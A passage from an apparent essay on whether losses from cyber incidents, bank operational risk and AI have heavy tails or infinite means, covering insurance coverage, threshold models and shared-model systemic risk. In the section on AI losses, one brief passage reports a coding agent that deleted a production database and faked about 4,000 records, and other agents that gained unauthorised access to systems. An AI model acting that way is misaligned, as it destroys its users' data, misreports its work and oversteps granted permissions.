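If every record costs the same, b is 1 and the two indices are equal. Wheatley and colleagues in effect assume this when they multiply their forecasts by about $200 a record to get hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But according to research that Henderson and colleagues cite, the cost per record falls as breaches grow, so b is below 1. With an index of 0.7 for records, the index for money is 0.875 if b is 0.8 and 1.4 if b is 0.5. The mean cost is finite whenever b is smaller than the index for records.

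Counting records also misses incidents that expose no data, such as the faulty 2024 update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disabled computers around the world and, by one estimate, cost $1.7 billion. Financial losses from breaches could therefore have a thinner tail than the number of records exposed, while cyber losses as a whole still have a heavy one.

### Missing and shortened losses

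Companies often avoid reporting incidents because they fear for their reputation. If they hide only small incidents, estimating the tail index above a higher threshold solves the problem, but it doesn't if the chance of disclosure keeps rising with size. If that chance doubles with every tenfold rise in the loss, the recorded tail index is 0.3 lower than the true one, so losses with a true index of 1.2 would appear to have an index of 0.9 and an infinite mean. This bias disappears above the size at which nearly every loss becomes public, but nobody knows what that size is. Almost 40% of the known breaches in Wheatley and colleagues' databases have no recorded size.

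Insurance limits have the opposite effect. An insurer pays nothing below the deductible or beyond the policy limit, so claims data understate the largest losses. If losses above $1 million have an index of 0.7 and every policy stops paying at $5 million, a Hill estimate from the payments would converge to about 1.04. That estimate would imply a finite mean, although the losses that companies or their customers bear would still have an infinite one. Henderson and colleagues counted victims instead of payments partly for this reason.

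Shared events are easy to miss because most databases list losses by company. A flaw that costs 5,000 companies $1 million each is a $5 billion event, but it appears as 5,000 ordinary losses. A supplier liable for the flaw would face the total, so a tail index estimated from company-level losses would understate the supplier's risk.

Short records can miss such events. Henderson and colleagues' own claims data start in 2020, but they cite a list of 24 cyber catastrophes over about 30 years in which 82% of the total cost came between 1998 and 2004. Security has changed since 2004, so the older losses may no longer be a good guide, but an analyst who leaves them out is assuming that they aren't.

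### What happened to banks' own models

Banks had much better data. In 2004 Marco Moscadelli analyzed more than 40,000 operational losses that the Basel Committee had collected from banks. He fitted a separate tail to each of eight business lines and found indices between 0.7 and 1.2, as Chen and colleagues report. Six of the eight were below 1, two of them significantly.

At the time, Basel II let banks calculate their operational-risk capital with internal models, under the advanced measurement approach. A typical model combined a distribution for the number of losses in a year with another for the size of each loss. Banks had to use their own losses, losses from other banks, hypothetical scenarios and an assessment of their business environment and internal controls, but they had considerable freedom in how to combine these four inputs.

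*Infinite-Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) explains that with a tail like Moscadelli's, a single event can dominate the total loss in such a model, known as a loss distribution approach (LDA) model, and one data point can substantially change the capital estimate. According to Wheatley and colleagues, with a tail index of 0.7, the largest loss is expected to be about 43% as large as all the others combined, and this ratio doesn't shrink as the record grows.

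A bank with ten losses a year above €1 million illustrates the second effect. When the tail is this heavy, a very large annual total almost always comes from one very large loss, so the 99.9% value at risk (VaR) is roughly 10,000^(1/α) million euros. That is about €2 billion at Moscadelli's highest tail index, 1.2, and more than €500 billion at his lowest, 0.7.

Now suppose the bank has recorded 50 such losses and estimates the index at exactly 1, which implies capital of €10 billion. If it then suffers one loss of €1 billion, the Hill estimate falls to 0.90 and the capital rises to about €29 billion, even though the bank's business may not have changed. A competitor that had been luckier, or whose analysts chose a different threshold, could hold a third as much.

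In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the internal models, saying that they were too complex and that banks' practices differed too much for anyone to compare the results or have confidence in the capital ratios. The heavy tail helps explain why the results were hard to compare, since small differences in method change them greatly when α is near 1, but it was not among the main reasons the Committee gave.

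The replacement is a formula that every bank calculates in the same way:

capital = B × ln[e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8].

B is 12% to 18% of a measure of the bank's income, with higher rates for larger banks. L is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over the past ten years. If L equals B, the logarithm is 1 and the capital is B.

The formula still uses an average of past losses, which is unreliable when α is 1 or less, but it limits how much one large loss can raise the capital requirement. For a bank with an income measure of €10 billion and average losses of €98 million a year, B and L are both €1.47 billion. A single loss of €1 billion raises the average by €100 million and the capital by about a quarter, to €1.83 billion. In the earlier example, a loss of the same size nearly tripled the capital. National supervisors can also set the logarithm to 1 and ignore past losses, as the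 EU has done.

This makes banks easier to compare, but the formula doesn't estimate how much capital any bank would need in a one-in-a-thousand year. The internal models that the committee abandoned had never really given precise estimates of this.

Modelling tail losses is likely to be at least as hard in a new field with fewer recorded losses. Banks had tens of thousands of recorded losses and spent more than a decade on the problem, but still did not produce comparable models. A regulator starting with a few dozen incidents would have little reason to let each firm fit its own tail, and a common formula would at least prevent firms from choosing the most favourable estimate. Basel's formula can't simply be copied, because it uses income as a rough guide to the scale of operational losses, and a regulator would first have to find an equivalent measure for the new field. Common rules for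 recording losses would be worth having from the start, whatever the formula.

### Whether pooling unlike events creates the heavy tail

Some infinite-mean fits may result from pooling dissimilar events. Suppose each company's losses follow a thin-tailed exponential distribution, but the companies' average losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8. An analyst who pooled all the losses would estimate an index of about 0.8 and report an infinite mean, even though every company's mean is finite. Maillart and Sornette explain breach sizes in much the same way.

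*Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (2023) supports this view. It divides 3,978 cyber losses into four incident types and finds that a lognormal distribution fits each type best, with different parameters for each. But the test compares the distributions by their fit to all the losses, most of which are moderate, so it reveals little about the far tail.

Other evidence suggests that sorting losses doesn't help much. Malavasi and colleagues (2024) tested how well common classifications of cyber incidents predicted the sizes of later losses. The classifications often did no better than random labels or no labels at all, though they helped predict how often incidents happen. The tests may have had too little statistical power to detect a modest improvement. Moscadelli also separated losses by business line and still found six indices below 1, but each line combined banks of very different sizes.

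How much pooling matters depends on who pays for the losses. A regulator setting capital for one company should use the losses a company of that size and type could cause, which the pooled index may greatly overstate. An insurer or government that covers the whole industry faces the pooled losses, whatever produced their tail. A supplier whose software runs in thousands of companies is closer to the insurer's position, because one flaw can make it liable for losses at all of them.

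## What is known about the tail of losses from AI

No long record of AI losses exists, so nobody can yet show whether they have a finite mean. An analyst may need hundreds of extreme losses to establish that the tail index (α) is below 1, which would make the mean infinite. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, notes a "dearth of empirical data on AI risk".

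Insurers' claims records don't supply the missing data on AI losses. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was "silent", meaning that it came from policies written for other risks, whose premiums didn't account for AI and whose terms didn't exclude it. An insurer that pays a claim under such a policy may well record it as a cyber incident or professional negligence rather than as an AI loss.

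AI also changes faster than a record of losses can build up. The blueprint reports that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, two years of losses would come from systems whose abilities, on that measure, differed by up to a factor of 64, but the usual estimators treat every loss as a draw from the same distribution.

### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses per incident

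The best available data count incidents instead of adding up losses. Between 2023 and 2025, the blueprint's index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while its index of AI use grew about 4.5 times each year. Over those two years, the number of incidents roughly quadrupled, but the number per unit of use fell by about 80%. The blueprint warns that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and that the indices combine very different things.

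Even a reliable fall in the incident rate would not be evidence about α. The expected cost is the number of incidents multiplied by the average loss, so a fivefold rise in the average loss would cancel an 80% fall in the rate. If the average loss is infinite, the expected cost stays infinite even when incidents become rarer.

The evidence on the size of losses consists of individual cases. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour the discount. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false claims in its AI search results, which had allegedly cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. According to the blueprint, some wrongful-death suits against AI companies could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

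These cases suggest that the largest losses are growing, but that can happen without any change in α. A fourfold rise in the number of incidents would by itself roughly double the largest loss at α = 2 and quadruple it at α = 1. Losses also grow when companies trust AI with more money. If every loss became ten times larger, the largest would too, and α would stay the same. The blueprint says only that the distribution "could become heavy-tailed".

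Estimating α would require the costs of many incidents, including those that never reach a court. The blueprint describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and faked about 4,000 records, and another agent that gained access to an internal McKinsey platform with more than 40,000 users, but it gives no loss for either. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organizations during security tests. Analysts can include such incidents in an estimate of the tail only after someone has estimated the losses.

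Such figures can be very uncertain. The blueprint puts American losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which did not involve AI, at tens of billions of dollars. Another estimate of the outage's cost is $1.7 billion.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers' choices give indirect evidence of which losses they think they can bear. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They sorted the threats into four groups:

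- Some insurers openly cover certain threats. Munich Re, for example, has insured since 2018 against model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world moves away from a model's training data.
- Older policies may cover others without mentioning AI, such as a fraud that uses a fake video of an executive.
- Insurers are actively excluding some threats, for instance by adding clauses on generative AI to general liability policies.
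- A few fall outside conventional private insurance altogether.

Leung and colleagues counted covered threats using insurers' public statements, including marketing. Their count is an upper bound because a policy's actual wording might not support a claim.

In the last group, the only problem they regard as new is that many companies depend on the same few AI models. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argues that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one client but can't readily price an AI provider's mistake that affects many clients at once.

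Many ordinary losses from one flaw can add up to a very large one, so this concern applies even if no single company's losses have a heavy tail. Leung and colleagues list six conditions for insurability, including independent losses, a limit on the largest loss and insurers' ability to assess the risk. An insurer might exclude AI because any one of these conditions fails, so an exclusion is weak evidence that losses have an infinite mean.

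Insurers may also have misjudged the risk. The blueprint cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's market thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

### The case that AI losses are ordinary

Much of the harm that AI does is of kinds insurers have long paid for, such as bad advice, defamation and lost data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that by 2030 a single company could buy billions of dollars of AI cover, provided insurers share data and agree on standards.

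The blueprint's precedents suggest that insurers can also help make the worst losses rarer. American anaesthetists and their insurers began pooling data on malpractice claims after premiums rose in the 1970s. By the 1990s, deaths had fallen from one patient in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage from 56% to 32%. AI developers might learn even faster, because a cycle of development, use and correction takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with about ten years for cars.

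However, a flaw in a widely used model can harm thousands of companies, while an anaesthetist's mistake harms one patient. The blueprint leaves the largest dangers, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism and loss of control over AI systems, out of its case for ordinary insurance. The case for insurability is convincing for most claims, but it can't show that AI losses as a whole have a finite mean, because a single cause of loss with an infinite mean, however rare, makes the overall mean infinite.

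### A heavy tail from crossing a threshold

Researchers lack enough data, so they have turned to models. Perrier describes an AI system in which some quantity z, such as computing power or autonomy, varies at random and sometimes passes a critical threshold c. The loss is zero until z passes c, when the system jumps to a new state and causes a loss that depends on the size of the jump.

The tail then depends on how the loss behaves above the threshold. One possibility is that it becomes unlimited as z approaches the threshold from above, for example as

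loss = (z − c)^(−r).

The loss exceeds y only if z lands within y^(−1/r) of the threshold c. If values of z just above c are about equally likely, the chance of this is proportional to y^(−1/r). The tail index is then 1/r, and the mean is infinite if r is 1 or more. But this version oddly implies that barely crossing the threshold does more harm than going far past it.

The other possibility is that the loss grows as z moves further past the threshold:

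loss = (z − c)^r.

The loss now exceeds y only if z exceeds the threshold by more than y^(1/r). If z has a power-law tail with index κ, the loss has a tail index of κ/r. If z is normally distributed, the loss has a finite mean for any r, and if z has a maximum, so does the loss. Perrier's main example uses this kind of loss function, so its heavy tail comes from an assumption about z.

The paper's theorem mixes the two versions. In its first half, the chance of a very large loss approaches the chance of crossing the threshold at all. Taken literally, this means that a crossing causes an infinite loss, which contradicts the Pareto-like tail in the second half. The model shows how a threshold could produce a loss with no finite mean, but Perrier gives no measured value of r or κ for any AI system, and he says that what z represents is still open to debate.

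### A high expected shortfall from a shared model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, need no power law. They are economists at the Federal Reserve, writing in a personal capacity, and they study many agents that run on the same AI model. With probability p, a fault or an attack hits the shared model and costs M per agent on average. The agents' other losses are independent, with a mean of μ. As the number of agents grows, the independent losses average out but the shared one does not. For p no greater than 1 − τ, expected shortfall (ES) per agent at confidence level τ approaches

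ES = M × p/(1 − τ) + μ.

If p is 1 − τ or more, the worst cases all involve the catastrophe, and ES reflects its full size.

Nagaraj and Lee derive that adding more agents doesn't dilute the shared loss. They assume the values of p and M, which they call illustrative. The mean is finite if M is finite.

The paper also examines whether interaction between agents can create a tail by itself. If each agent adds half of its peers' average harm to its own, the formula's result doubles. But without a shared shock, expected shortfall (ES) still equals the mean, so the interaction raises the average without adding a tail. A tail appears only if agents influence one another more strongly under stress.

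Past incidents can be a poor guide to future losses because attackers choose their targets. Suppose an attack on one firm does $10 million of damage, while an attack on a shared model does $1 million of damage at every firm that uses it. The second attack costs the attacker $90 million more in effort and expected punishment. An attacker who values each dollar of damage at a dollar will switch to attacking the model once more than 100 firms use it, while one who ignores the costs will switch once more than ten do. Most past attackers were criminals seeking profit from easier targets, so their attacks are weak evidence of what a hostile state might do.

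This is a good reason not to estimate the worst attack from past ones, but it isn't evidence that such an attack is likely. A record with no such attack is consistent with both a serious danger and a negligible one, so p has to be estimated from other evidence. Nagaraj and Lee suggest starting with tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The argument also doesn't apply to accidents, because nobody chooses where they happen.

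### A catastrophe of fixed size

The same formula gives the capital needed for a catastrophe whose size is known. Take the $16 trillion estimate for COVID-19 as the loss, and ignore all smaller losses. (The blueprint's own figure for American losses from the pandemic is about $20 trillion in 2026 dollars.)

| Yearly chance of the loss | Mean loss per year | 99% value at risk (VaR) | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
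| 0.01% | $1.6 billion | 0 | $160 billion |
| 0.1% | $16 billion | 0 | $1.6 trillion |
| 0.5% | $80 billion | 0 | $8 trillion |
| 1% | $160 billion | 0 | $16 trillion |
| 2% | $320 billion | $16 trillion | $16 trillion |

At a yearly chance of 0.5%, the catastrophe makes up half of the worst 1% of cases, so ES is $8 trillion, or more if smaller losses are included. Even a developer able to pay $1 trillion would have an eighth of that. If holding capital costs 10% a year more than the capital earns, holding $8 trillion would cost $800 billion a year, ten times the expected loss.

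A firm cannot hold enough capital in this case, even though the mean loss is finite. By contrast, the Pareto loss with α = 1 and a minimum of $1 million has no finite mean without a ceiling, but with a $1 trillion ceiling its 99% ES is only about $1 billion. A regulator judging whether a firm can hold enough capital therefore learns more from the size and probability of the worst plausible loss than from whether the mean is finite.

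Splitting users between two AI models would not necessarily reduce ES. If each model had an independent 0.5% chance of causing an $8 trillion loss, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1%, and ES would still be $8 trillion. With four models, each with the same independent chance of causing a $4 trillion loss, ES would fall to about $4 trillion.

Reducing the probability would help more. At a yearly chance of 0.05%, ES would be $800 billion, but a regulator could hardly confirm such an improvement from experience. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 95% if the yearly chance is 0.5% and 99.5% if it is 0.05%, so a quiet decade is only weak evidence for the lower figure. If deaths are counted in money, the size of the loss can also depend on the value chosen for a life.

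### How much to spend on prevention

If no firm can hold enough capital, society can still spend money on making the catastrophe less likely. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much would be worthwhile. His baseline assumptions are

- a one-time 1% risk that AI kills everyone at the end of a decade,
- that spending can remove at most half of this risk,
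- that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part,
- a value of $10 million per life, or about 180 times a person's annual consumption,
- risk aversion (η) of 2, and
- no weight on future generations.

Under these assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. When he draws the assumptions at random from wide ranges, the average recommended spending is above 8% of GDP. Some combinations justify no spending, mainly those where the risk is low and prevention is ineffective.

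The result is finite because Jones fixes both the probability of the worst outcome and how bad it is. His value of life plays the same role as Weitzman's λ, but it covers only people's own lives. Weitzman expected a far higher figure for a whole civilization. Giving weight to future generations would also raise Jones's estimates.

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's other figures. He values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of a year's GDP and remove only about two-thirds of that risk. The equation in the March 2025 version seems to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending. If all ten years of costs were included, the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents of benefit, and the optimal spending in the baseline case would be zero.

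With the same correction, a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The case for heavy spending may therefore depend on the risk being closer to those estimates than to his cautious 1%. According to Gilson (2026), Jones says he can't give an exact figure.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also obtain a finite result. They find that society would permanently give up at least 10% of its annual consumption to avoid the risk, even at a probability of about 1%, the figure they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Their baseline assumes an η of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% a year and AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year, which makes the future unusually valuable. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. But the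 10% is what society would give up to eliminate the risk entirely, and how much it should spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

### Weitzman's test applied to AI

In Weitzman's terms, what people know about AI comes from experience (n) and prior understanding (k). The record of experience is short, and it grows slowly because developers keep replacing the systems it describes. A loss caused by a 2023 chatbot may reveal little about an agent that can work alone for hours.

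Prior understanding varies more between systems. A customer-service agent that can approve 1,000 refunds a day of up to $500 each can't pay out more than $500,000 in a day, and we can know that without a loss record. The limit comes from the agent's permissions, much as Weitzman's confidence in modified crops came from natural selection. Such a limit is much harder to name for a general model that thousands of companies use with broad permissions, or that criminals might steal.

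By this test, an analyst can reasonably leave out the extreme tail for the first kind of system, but has to justify leaving it out for the second. The test doesn't show that losses from the second kind of system have an infinite mean.

Developers can improve k by design, which nobody can do for asteroids. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, monitoring can't reduce the chance of an irreversible action, such as a completed payment, because the action is over before anyone can respond. Removing the agent's ability to make the payment does reduce it. Limiting permissions this way also gives an insurer a maximum loss that doesn't depend on past data, provided the agent can't get around the limit.
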